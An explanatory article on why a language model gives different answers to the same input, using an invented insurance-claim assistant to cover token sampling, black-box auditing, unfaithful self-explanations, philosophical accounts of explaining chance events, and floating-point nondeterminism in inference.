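# Explaining why a generative model gave one answer rather than another without seeing inside it

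## How a model produces an answer, and what an outsider can see of it

Explaining a generative model from outside means working out why it gave one answer rather than another by studying its inputs and outputs. A generative model is a program trained on a very large number of examples to produce text, images or other material; a language model produces text. Most people use these models through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The companies that own the strongest models keep the inner workings private, so users can only send requests and examine the replies.

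In an invented case, an insurer runs an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant receives a claim file with three documents: a household policy that covers sudden escapes of water but excludes slow leaks, a letter in which the claimant reports that a kitchen pipe burst overnight, and a note in which the insurer's adjuster mentions an old-looking stain under the sink. The assistant answers "refuse". When a clerk runs the same file again, it answers "pay", and the clerk's manager asks why the answer changed.

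Part of the difference may be due to chance, and understanding how requires knowing how the assistant produces an answer.

### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, give the example of "picture", which is one token, and "picnic", which is two ("pic" and "nic"). The model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Its context is everything it receives for one answer, including instructions, conversation, documents and tool results. For the insurer's assistant, the context is the insurer's instructions and the three documents.

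Given a context, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic. The model passes the context through its layers and arrives at a list of numbers, $h$, which carries information from the whole context. Each token $i$ has its own learned list of numbers, $w_i$, and a learned constant, $b_i$. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the constant:

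$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

The score $z_i$ is high when the token suits the context. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The exponential makes all the numbers positive, and the division makes them sum to one. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top scores.

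Suppose the assistant has begun its working with the word "The", and that only three tokens could come next: "stain", "pipe" and "policy", with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1. They add up to 12.87, so the probability of "stain" is 7.39/12.87, or about 57%. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential is taken, which makes "stain" even more likely.

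| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stain | 2.0 | 57.4% | 72.1% |
| pipe | 1.5 | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| policy | 0 | 7.8% | 1.3% |

As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the most likely token. Software that accepts a temperature of exactly zero usually picks that token each time, because the formula would divide by zero.

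At any other temperature, the software picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. It draws a number between 0 and 1 and checks where it falls. At temperature 1, a number below 0.574 gives "stain", one from 0.574 up to 0.922 gives "pipe", and anything higher gives "policy". So 0.31 gives "stain" and 0.63 gives "pipe". (At temperature 0.5, 0.63 would give "stain", because the range for "stain" then extends to 0.721.) The numbers normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly when started from the same state. Someone who controls the whole machine can therefore replay a run token for token, but the clerk doesn't have that control.

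Chance affects the selection, not the scoring. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the same context, model and numerical conditions produce the same scores every time.

### How one early token changes the rest

The chosen token becomes part of the context, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next token, so each choice affects all the later ones. A long answer repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times.

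Suppose Monday's draw gave "stain". The text now reads "The stain", which raises the scores of words about age and slow damage. A few sentences later, the written reasoning has reached the exclusion for slow leaks, and "refuse" is almost certain. On the rerun, with identical documents, the draw gave "pipe", and the text went on to a burst, then to sudden escapes of water, and then to "pay".

Most differences between tokens are harmless. For example, two runs will often word the same refusal differently. Differences matter more in an agent, a system in which a model's output can trigger actions such as database searches or payments. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent for which a few different tokens determine whether it looks up an order or escalates the case to a human. That action changes what information comes back, and therefore the context for everything after it.

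It follows that the model has no single answer to the claim file. What it defines, under fixed settings, is an output distribution: the probabilities of all the outputs it could give to one context. The probability of a particular text $o_1, \dots, o_L$ in context $c$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the context and the tokens before it:

$$P(o_1, \dots, o_L \mid c) = \prod_{n=1}^{L} p(o_n \mid c, o_1, \dots, o_{n-1})$$

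A run is one complete generation from a given context, ending in an answer or an action. Each run is one draw from this distribution. The answer rate is the share of runs from one context that end in a given answer.

Some more invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Suppose that at temperature 1, 85% of the runs that begin "The stain" end in "refuse", against 20% of those that begin "The pipe" and 50% of those that begin "The policy". The answer rate for "refuse" is then

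$$0.574 \times 0.85 + 0.348 \times 0.20 + 0.078 \times 0.50 \approx 0.60$$

If "pay" is the only other answer, about 24% of all pairs of runs (0.60 × 0.40) will give a refusal followed by a payment, even when nothing has changed between them. The manager could have seen this ordinary variation. A new model version or a change in how the provider's servers did the arithmetic could also explain the difference, and she can't identify the cause from two answers alone.

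Nobody can write out a model's full output distribution. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible continuations of only 20 tokens. People therefore learn about the distribution by sampling from it. The same is true of image generators, which also typically start from random numbers, in their case a field of noise that the model turns into a picture.

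### What the insurer can see

The insurer has black-box access to the model, meaning that it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights (the numbers that training fixed), the activations (the numbers the model computes during a run, such as $h$ above) or the gradients (which measure how the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, so professional auditors are often in much the same position.

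Researchers use the term "grey-box" differently. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, treat token probabilities as "grey-box" information, a step above black-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for a firm that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, prompts and retrieved documents but not the weights. By their definition, the insurer is a grey-box investigator, and an outside regulator who has only inputs and outputs is a black-box one. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but outsiders do differ in how much of the context they know. The insurer knows most of it because it wrote its own instructions and chose its own documents, while someone typing into a chat app knows less. As Conde and colleagues note, app users often cannot change the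 settings, their earlier messages affect later answers, and the app may add a "system prompt", a set of standing instructions that its owner does not have to publish.

A researcher with the weights can also read the exact probability of every token, replay a run, inspect the activations, or train the model further and watch what changes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor without inside access can only collect examples and look for a pattern. One with access can check whether a classifier can tell, from the model's activations alone, if the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence against tailoring than any number of examples.

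They object more generally that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. That seems right, and it is decisive for an auditor who has to vouch for a system's safety. The insurer's manager wants only an account of one kind of decision on one kind of file, and black-box access has merits for that purpose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because AI systems are easy to query repeatedly and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Access to the weights would not by itself explain a decision. Casper and colleagues themselves call the methods for reading internal representations imperfect, and *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on explaining outputs from inputs, goes further, arguing that research into model internals has so far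 delivered little to users.

Outsiders can now see less of how a model answers than they once could. Token probabilities would be very useful to the insurer, since 57% for "stain" and 35% for "pipe" would show immediately that the model could easily have given either answer. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-4 and Gemini return probabilities only for the few likeliest tokens, while GPT-5 and Claude return none. Access is inconsistent, though. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message that probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, yet gets some from GPT-5.1. The insurer may also be unable to set the temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that requests which set it can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model released in October. On such a model, the insurer can't read the probabilities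 or sharpen them by lowering the temperature, and has to estimate answer rates by running the same file many times.

### Reasoning traces, self-explanations and faithfulness

Many current models write a long text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In the claim-file case, this is where "The stain" or "The pipe" would appear. The model generates the trace token by token, like any other text. Hydari and Iqbal point out that ordinary sampling over a long string of tokens is enough to produce two different traces. The difference is therefore not evidence that the network weighed two lines of argument and picked one at random.

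Users of the leading closed models mostly cannot read the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the interface omits it by default on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary, though it reports how many tokens the reasoning used. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement of "thought summaries". If the insurer's assistant runs on one of these models, the word that sent Monday's run towards "refuse" may be in text that nobody at the insurer will see, and the summary may well leave it out.

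The clerk can also ask the assistant why it refused. The reply is a self-explanation, meaning the reasons a model gives for its own answer. If the clerk asks after the answer is given, the reply cannot have helped cause that answer. The model generates the reply from a context that now contains the word "refuse", and a sensible-sounding justification is a likely continuation of that context whatever led to the refusal. A trace, by contrast, could have influenced the answer, because it comes first and all of its tokens were in the context from which the model generated the answer. Even so, the reasons written in the trace may not be the ones that led to the answer.

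That question is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the output. Casper and colleagues cite a similar requirement from the US standards agency NIST, that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". A sensible explanation is easily mistaken for a faithful one. "I refused because the stain points to a slow leak" may be sound insurance practice, but it is unfaithful if the refusal actually depended on, say, the adjuster's note coming last in the file. Casper and colleagues report that language models' justifications tend not to be faithful, and Conde and colleagues observe that a model may list the textbook factors regardless of what happened inside it.

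The insurer can aim for a partial, contextual explanation, which describes how the answers depend on the context but not the computation that produces them. For example (the numbers are again invented), the assistant might refuse in 60% of runs with the adjuster's note in the file, and in 5% with the sentence about the stain removed. The manager could act on that, for instance by having adjusters record how old a stain is. She would still not know how the model represents the stain, or what it would do with a kind of file that nobody has tried. Even this modest kind of explanation can mislead. Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box techniques do so because they fail to identify which features of the input caused the output, so the quality of the explanation depends heavily on how the insurer chooses its comparisons.

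## Deciding which "why" question can be answered

Someone who asks why the assistant refused the burst-pipe claim could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The manager may want to know why Monday's run refused the claim when the rerun paid it. To answer that, the insurer needs records showing whether both runs had the same context, model version and settings, and ideally the text each run produced. She may instead want to know why the assistant refuses this file as often as it does, say in 60% of runs. The insurer then needs far more than two runs to measure the rate, and then more runs with parts of the file altered to find out what the rate depends on. Or she may want to know why the rate differs between two files, two wordings of the instructions or two dates. That takes many runs on each side and a list of everything that differs between the sides, because any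 of those differences could be responsible.

People confuse these questions because one fact can look like an answer to all of them. The mention of a stain in the adjuster's note could plausibly explain why the refusal rate is high, and why it is higher than on a file with no stain. But it can't explain why Monday's run ended in refusal and the rerun in payment, since both runs had the note.

If the two runs differed only by chance, it isn't obvious that anything is left to explain. Philosophers of science have debated this since long before language models existed, often using radioactive atoms as an example, and most of their arguments also apply to these models.

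### Lewis on "why this rather than that?"

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, which is everything that led up to it. Causal histories are enormous, so people narrow their questions, sometimes by asking a contrastive question of the form "why this rather than that?". For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains was also among the causes, but it doesn't answer the question because it would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. A good answer gives something in the actual history that the history of the alternative would have lacked.

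The choice of alternative can change the answer to a "why" question. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, observes that a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a failure to store food may explain why India had one and other countries did not. Similarly, if the insurer's assistant can also refer a claim to a human, "why refuse rather than pay?" and "why refuse rather than refer?" may have different answers. In AI research, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) builds this idea into a formal causal model.

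If the outcome is a matter of chance, Lewis argues that the other outcome would have had exactly the same history. No feature of that history distinguishes the two, so the contrastive question has no positive answer, however lopsided the odds. The plain question "why did this happen?" still has answers, because the outcome has causes. Lewis thinks this is why people readily explain chance events but also insist that nothing explains why chance goes one way rather than the other. Percival (1999) is less satisfied with this division, and argues in *The Explanation of Chance Events* that even a chance event with a substantial explanation can, in a sense, happen for no reason.

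In the claim-file case, Lewis's argument applies to the draw of the first differing word, setting aside for now where the random numbers come from. Until the software picked "stain" on Monday and "pipe" on the rerun, both runs had the same documents and the same probabilities, which don't explain why either draw went as it did. After the draw, the histories differed, and runs that begin "The stain" end in "refuse" far more often than those that begin "The pipe". An insurer that could see that word could therefore fairly cite it as part of the reason Monday's run refused rather than paid. Resampling, covered in a later section, can locate such points. But citing the word still leaves an earlier chance event unexplained, namely why the draw gave "stain".

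### Railton on improbable outcomes

In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), Peter Railton works out what an answer to the plain question should contain. He argues against Carl Hempel, who held that an explanation of a chance event must show that the event was very likely. Railton imagines a genuinely random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's view, someone could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, although the same process produces both results.

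Railton's main example is a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle during some very short interval. Such nuclei last for billions of years on average, so the probability was tiny. His explanation has three parts:

1. Quantum theory yields a law that gives every such nucleus a definite probability of decaying in an interval of that length.
2. The law applies to this nucleus, so this nucleus had that probability.
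3. The nucleus did in fact decay.

Nothing here shows that the decay had to happen or that anyone should have expected it. Railton thinks this is right, because neither is true.

On this pattern, we explain Monday's refusal by saying that the model turns the file into token probabilities, that drawing from them leads to "refuse" 60% of the time, and that it did so on Monday. We explain the rerun the same way, with "pay" and 40%. The explanation would work equally well for an answer that comes up 3% of the time, so a rare answer need not have had a special cause, even if a manager feels that it must have.

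But the insurer can't fully supply this explanation. Railton wants the probability to follow from an account of the mechanism. A falling barometer predicts bad weather without causing it, and in his view even the fact that falling air pressure brings bad weather explains little until someone shows how. The insurer got its 60% by counting. It knows in outline how sampling works, but not how the model arrives at these probabilities for this file.

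Counting can also mislead, as another of Railton's examples shows. About 99% of cases of infectious mononucleosis involve swollen lymph glands. The process that causes the swelling may fail at random 1% of the time, or 1% of patients may start out with an unrecognised condition that always prevents the swelling, in which case chance plays no part.

A refusal rate can hide the same kind of split. Suppose the provider sends half of the insurer's requests to an old model version that refuses this file in 90% of runs, and half to a new one that refuses it in 30%. The insurer would count 60% overall, although neither version refuses at that rate. If Monday's request went to the old version and the rerun to the new one, the manager's question about the two runs has an informative answer after all. Attributing the difference to chance therefore requires evidence that the conditions matched.

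### Lipton's demand for an actual difference

Lipton thinks that Lewis's test for a contrastive explanation is too easy to pass. Suppose that Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would pass the test, because it would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But it wouldn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton requires an actual difference, meaning a cause of the outcome that has no counterpart in the case where the outcome didn't occur. In his main example, Smith develops paresis, a disease that only people with syphilis get, and Jones doesn't. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill only if Jones did not have syphilis.

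If the assistant refuses the burst-pipe file in 60% of runs and a neighbour's file in 5%, the stain could explain the difference only if the neighbour's file has no stain in it. Checking this takes a minute, but it is easy to skip when the stain already seems like a good reason.

Two runs of one file are a different case, and Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, helps to show why. He points out that "rather than" can contrast what happened in a case with what could have happened in it (Smith fell ill, but he might not have), or it can contrast two actual cases that turned out differently, such as Smith and Jones. To explain the second kind of contrast, we need a single generalisation that gives different results for the two cases. "People with untreated syphilis, and no others, get paresis" would do that for Smith and Jones, if it were strictly true. "The assistant refuses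 this file in 60% of runs" doesn't do it for Monday's run and the rerun, because it gives 60% for both.

Lipton adds that the comparison with Jones is a substitute. People would like to compare Smith with Smith as he would have been without the disease, but nobody can observe that, so they look for someone similar. The insurer is better placed than the doctor because it can run the same file a hundred times with the sentence about the stain and a hundred times without it, keeping the rest of the context fixed. Two separate claim files would differ in dozens of ways, and Lipton admits that he still has to work out what an explanation requires when there are several differences at once.

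### Hitchcock's condition

Christopher Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, rejects the position that Lewis defends. He argues that anyone who accepts explanations of chance events should accept contrastive explanations of them as well. On his account, a factor is relevant to "why this rather than that?" if it changes the odds between the two outcomes. Writing $C$ for the factor, and holding the rest of the context fixed, the condition for the claim file is

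$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{refuse or pay}, C) \neq P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{refuse or pay})$$

An experimenter will usually find it easier to compare runs with the factor and runs without it:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{refuse or pay}, C) \neq P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{refuse or pay}, \text{not } C)$$

The two versions are equivalent as long as $C$ is sometimes present and sometimes absent. The probability on the right of the first line is then a weighted average of the probabilities with and without $C$, so the probability with $C$ differs from that average exactly when it differs from the probability without $C$.

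The condition "refuse or pay" means that only runs with one of those two answers count. Some more invented figures show why this matters. Suppose the insurer tries two changes separately: removing the sentence about the stain, and adding an instruction to refer doubtful claims to a human.

| Context (100 runs each) | Refuse | Pay | Refer | Refusals as a share of "refuse" and "pay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
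| Original file and instructions | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Sentence about the stain removed | 5 | 95 | 0 | 5% |
| Instruction to refer doubtful claims added | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |

The stain meets Hitchcock's condition, since the share is 60% with it and 5% without it. The added instruction doesn't, because it halves both refusals and payments, so the odds of refusing rather than paying stay at three to two. The instruction is relevant to why the assistant refers a claim rather than refusing it, but not to why it refuses a claim rather than paying it.

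"Not $C$" also needs spelling out. Hitchcock elsewhere gives the example of a golfer who slices the ball and gets a hole-in-one. Compared with a clean hit, the slice made a hole-in-one less likely. Compared with not swinging at all, it made one more likely. He thinks that neither comparison is objectively the correct one. "Without the stain" is just as open: the insurer could delete the sentence, replace it with "no sign of earlier leaks" or leave out the whole note, and it might well get three different rates. (How to design such changes is the subject of a later section.)

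Elliott Sober (2020), in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses*, objects that a shift in the odds is not enough to explain why one outcome occurred rather than another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and gets heads, but would otherwise have tossed a coin biased towards tails. Choosing the fair coin raised the probability of heads, but Sober says that tossing it doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. He also requires that the actual outcome was more probable than the alternative, given the cause.

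On the figures above, the file with the stain passes Sober's test for the 60 refusals, because 60% is more than 40%. It fails for the 40 payments, so it does not explain why those runs paid rather than refused. If the stain had raised the refusal rate from 5% to only 40%, it would have met Hitchcock's condition but failed Sober's test.

The insurer doesn't have to settle whether the stain explains why a particular run refused rather than paid. Everyone in that dispute can accept that removing the sentence cuts the refusal rate from 60% to 5%. Hitchcock's condition is probably the most useful of these ideas in practice because it translates directly into a measurement, but it is weak. A factor that raises the refusal rate from 1% to 2% meets it, and few managers would accept that factor as the reason for a refusal. Sober's objection is a good argument for reporting both rates, not only that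 a factor "made a difference".

### If the random numbers were not really random

One could object that the outcome wasn't a matter of chance, as all this assumes. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and programmers set its starting state with a number called a seed. Given the model, the context, the seed and the exact arithmetic, only one output was possible. Hydari and Iqbal provide code to demonstrate this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early language model. Both copies sample their tokens, but with the same prompt and seed they should produce identical text.

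Railton would take the objection seriously. He excludes processes that merely look random, because "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* lists Sober and Michael Strevens among those who think that chance is compatible with determinism, and Lewis among those who don't. Strevens develops an account of physical probability for deterministic systems in *Probability Out Of Determinism*. So by Lewis's and Railton's standards, their arguments about chance do not strictly apply to ordinary sampling by computer. The question of why Monday's run refused rather than paid then has a true answer, which is that the generator was in one state and not another.

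That answer is of very little use, because the word a draw gives depends on the order of the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with insurance. In the earlier example, a draw of 0.31 gave "stain" and a draw of 0.63 gave "pipe", because "stain" came first in the list. If the software had listed "pipe" first, "pipe" would have had the range up to 0.348, and "stain" the range from 0.348 to 0.922. The draw of 0.31 would then have given "pipe" and the draw of 0.63 "stain", so the two runs would have swapped their opening words even though every probability was the same.

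Someone who knew the seed and controlled everything else could therefore replay Monday's refusal repeatedly. This helps with debugging, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for checking whether a change in behaviour came from, for example, the way the software assembled the prompt. But a seed is not a reason to refuse a claim, because it has no connection with pipes, stains or policy terms. Knowing that it led to a refusal here doesn't help predict the outcome of the next claim, or even of this one after a small edit, since the edit could change the probabilities and so the range that each token covers.

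Sober discusses a similar case, an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and 80% are red. A thousand random draws give 205 green balls and 795 red ones. A deterministic explanation might need a separate physical story for each draw, whereas the contents of the urn explain all of them at once. Sober sees merit in both explanations, the first for its detail and the second for its unification. For the manager, unification matters more, because a list of a hundred seeds would explain a hundred answers one at a time and leave out what they have in common.

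Even if the objection is right, the other two questions can still be answered. If the seed determines the outcome of each run, the refusal rate is the share of seeds that lead to a refusal. That share is still a fact about the model and the file, and it falls from 60% to 5% when the stain is removed.

Some commercial APIs offer outsiders a seed-like setting, but Hydari and Iqbal note that the provider may promise only to try to make outputs repeatable, because the systems behind the API can change.

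### From a vague question to a test

The following steps turn "why did it refuse?" into something that the insurer can test.

1. Name the answer and the alternative, for example "refuse" rather than "pay", and decide how to count runs that end in neither.
2. Decide whether the question is about two runs, one rate or a difference between rates.
3. If it is about two runs, compare their contexts, model versions and settings. If something differed, test whether that difference changes the rate. If everything appears to match, treat the change of answer as sampling for the time being, and ask about the rate instead.
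4. Choose one factor that might affect the rate, and write down exactly what will replace it.
5. Before starting the runs, write down what result would count against that factor.

The manager might end up asking, "On Monday's file, with the same instructions and model version, does deleting the sentence about the stain lower the share of refusals by at least 20 percentage points, counting only runs that end in refusal or payment?" If the share barely changes, she should look for another explanation, even if the stain seemed a plausible one.

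## Recording the conditions and finding where the difference came from

To compare Monday's run with the rerun, the manager needs a record of both. She can't put one together afterwards, because by then staff may have edited the documents, a database may have changed, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. The insurer has to record the conditions of every run as it happens, because no one knows in advance which runs will need explaining.

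Hydari and Iqbal advise developers to log an agent's whole path, since the final answer alone often hides where a difference entered. For the claims assistant, a good record would contain:

- the complete context, exactly as the software sent it, including the instructions, the documents in their order, the descriptions of any tools, and automatic additions such as the date
- the model that the insurer requested and the model that answered
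- every setting, including the actual value of any that the insurer left at its default
- the time, any region or speed option, and the version of the software library that sent the request
- each tool call and exactly what came back
- the raw output, with any reasoning summary or token probabilities, and the reason the run ended
- what the insurer's own software did next, including retries, checks and the answer it filed

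All of these items can change without anyone at the insurer noticing. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an optional feature that retries a request on another model if the safety filters decline it, so the model that answers may not be the one the insurer asked for. According to the same guide, Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium" effort (a setting for how much the model thinks), whereas Opus 5 defaulted to "high". A log entry reading "effort: default" would therefore mean "high" before the switch and "medium" after it. A routine library update can matter too. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list new library versions, released in October, that use a newer version of the API by default.

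### Checking the layers one at a time

Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation into layers, according to where in the system they enter. Applied to the claim file, their layers look like this:

| Layer | What might have differed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Context construction | The software fetched a different edition of the policy | Compare the two saved contexts |
| Parsing and orchestration | The software misread an unfinished answer | Compare the raw output with the answer on file |
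| Tools and environment | A database lookup failed on Monday | Compare the saved tool results, then rerun with Monday's |
| Serving | Different hardware, server load or model version changed the token scores | Compare model names, and test the same files at intervals |
| Sampling | The draw gave "stain" on Monday and "pipe" on the rerun | Send one saved context many times |

They add a layer for business consequences, such as a wrongly refused claim, which build up from all the others.

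Context, parsing and tools are the easiest to check, because the insurer largely controls them and only has to compare saved text. Running the same file again doesn't guarantee the same context. The software may search a document store for the policy and retrieve last year's wording one day and the current wording the next. Or the clerk may have rerun the file in a conversation that still contained Monday's exchange. A program that compares two texts line by line will find such a difference in seconds.

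Parsing is the step where ordinary software turns the model's text into an action. Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort setting, and advises developers to allow for this when setting the limit on output length. If the insurer upgraded but kept its old limit, Monday's run could have used up its tokens before reaching a verdict. Software that treats everything except "pay" as a refusal would then have filed "refuse". The manager could then spend weeks looking for the model's reasons when the parsing software had produced the refusal.

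If the assistant can look up the claimant's earlier claims, a failed lookup on Monday would have changed the context for everything after it. Tools run by the provider can change too. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic changed the web-fetching tool in its hosted agent service to retrieve only addresses that have already appeared in the session. With the same model and instructions, an agent that tried to open any other address would have got a page before that date and an error after it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend testing with recorded tool results or a frozen copy of the environment, because a rerun against live data is a different experiment.

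Finding a difference is not the same as finding the cause, especially if there are several. Suppose the records show that the rerun used both a newer edition of the policy and a newer model version. The insurer can run the file 100 times in each of the four combinations. With invented results for the refusal rate:

| | Monday's policy edition | Rerun's policy edition |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's model version | 60% | 22% |
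| Rerun's model version | 58% | 20% |

The newer policy edition lowers the refusal rate by 38 percentage points with either model. Changing the model lowers it by two points, which could easily be chance. So the edition is the difference that matters, but it did not guarantee that the rerun would end in payment. One run in five under the rerun's conditions still ends in refusal. All four combinations of edition and model are worth running because two changes can interact. For instance, the new edition might have made a difference only with the new model.

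If the contexts, tool results and parsing all match, the difference came from sampling or serving, neither of which the insurer can observe directly. The traditional way to separate them is to set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, but this works less well than one would expect.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

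Identical requests can still produce different text at temperature zero, because rounding can shift the scores slightly between runs. Computers store the numbers in floating point, a format that keeps only a limited number of significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total.

A machine that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1230 gives 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals,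 although the exact total was zero.

This doesn't yet explain why the order would change from one run to the next. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide work among many cores that may finish in an unpredictable order. This is a popular explanation for the change, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects it for language models. It points out that a GPU can multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and get exactly the same result every time. It also argues that computing a model's token scores involves no step that needs to depend on which core finishes first.

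The number of other customers' requests the server is handling changes. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes requests in groups, or batches. With a large batch, each core can work through a whole sum for one request, but with a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add up the parts. The insurer's request contains the same numbers either way, but they are added in a different order, which changes the rounding. The other customers' text doesn't leak into the answer. The insurer can't see or control how busy the server is, so the effect looks random to the insurer.

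Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

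The lab then replaced the kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a much smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one of the kernels. The lab had not put much effort into optimisation, so the slowdown is probably smaller now. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic option, based on the same work, in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can use this option, but the insurer rents its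 model, so it depends on what the provider chooses to install.

The 80 different texts probably reached far fewer than 80 different conclusions. Both birthplaces, for example, are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. But small differences can grow. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version all change models' responses, and that the problem is worst in reasoning models, where rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

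### When rounding noise matters

Most models run at temperatures above zero, where sampling already makes the output vary. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much variation rounding noise adds by recording token probabilities instead of text. They gave test questions to four open-weight models on four types of chip, in batches of 2 to 16 requests, and repeated each configuration 50 times. They compared probabilities only up to the point where the first run diverged, so that the preceding text was the same in every comparison.

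For each token, they looked at the probabilities of the ten most likely candidates. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The larger variations were in probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, though the boundary isn't sharp and they give the range as 0.1 to 0.9 in their abstract. The pattern was much the same for every model and chip, but the variation grew with batch size.

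The explanation lies in softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that the scores vary by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. With only two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the probability $p$ of the first by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.16 when $p$ is 0.2 or 0.8, and 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99. The same noise therefore shifts a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as far as a probability of 0.99.

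In the claim-file example, "stain" had a probability of 57.4% and "pipe" 34.8%, so both are in the sensitive range. If rounding raises the score of "stain" from 2.00 to 2.05, its probability rises to 58.6%. If the earlier figures for what happens after each opening word still hold, the overall refusal rate rises from 59.6% to 60.4%. Noise of this size can't explain why an assistant refuses 60% of the time instead of 5%, and it adds very little to the variation that sampling already produces.

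A small shift in the scores can still change an individual run. With the original scores, a random draw of 0.58 gives "pipe", because the range for "stain" ends at 0.574. With the shifted scores, that range ends at 0.586, so the same draw gives "stain". About one draw in 80 falls between those two endpoints, but a long answer takes many draws. That's why fixing the seed doesn't guarantee an exact replay on a shared server. Fu and colleagues conclude that noise will have a real effect on generated text at temperatures above zero. That seems right for the wording of a single run, though their experiment didn't measure how often the final answer changes.

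At temperature zero, the effect depends on how close the top two scores are. With "stain" at 2.00 and "pipe" at 1.50, the model still picks "stain" after a shift of 0.05. If "pipe" had scored 1.99, the same shift could put "pipe" first, which might change the verdict. Many decisions would be stable at temperature zero, but a few borderline ones would change for no reason the insurer could find.

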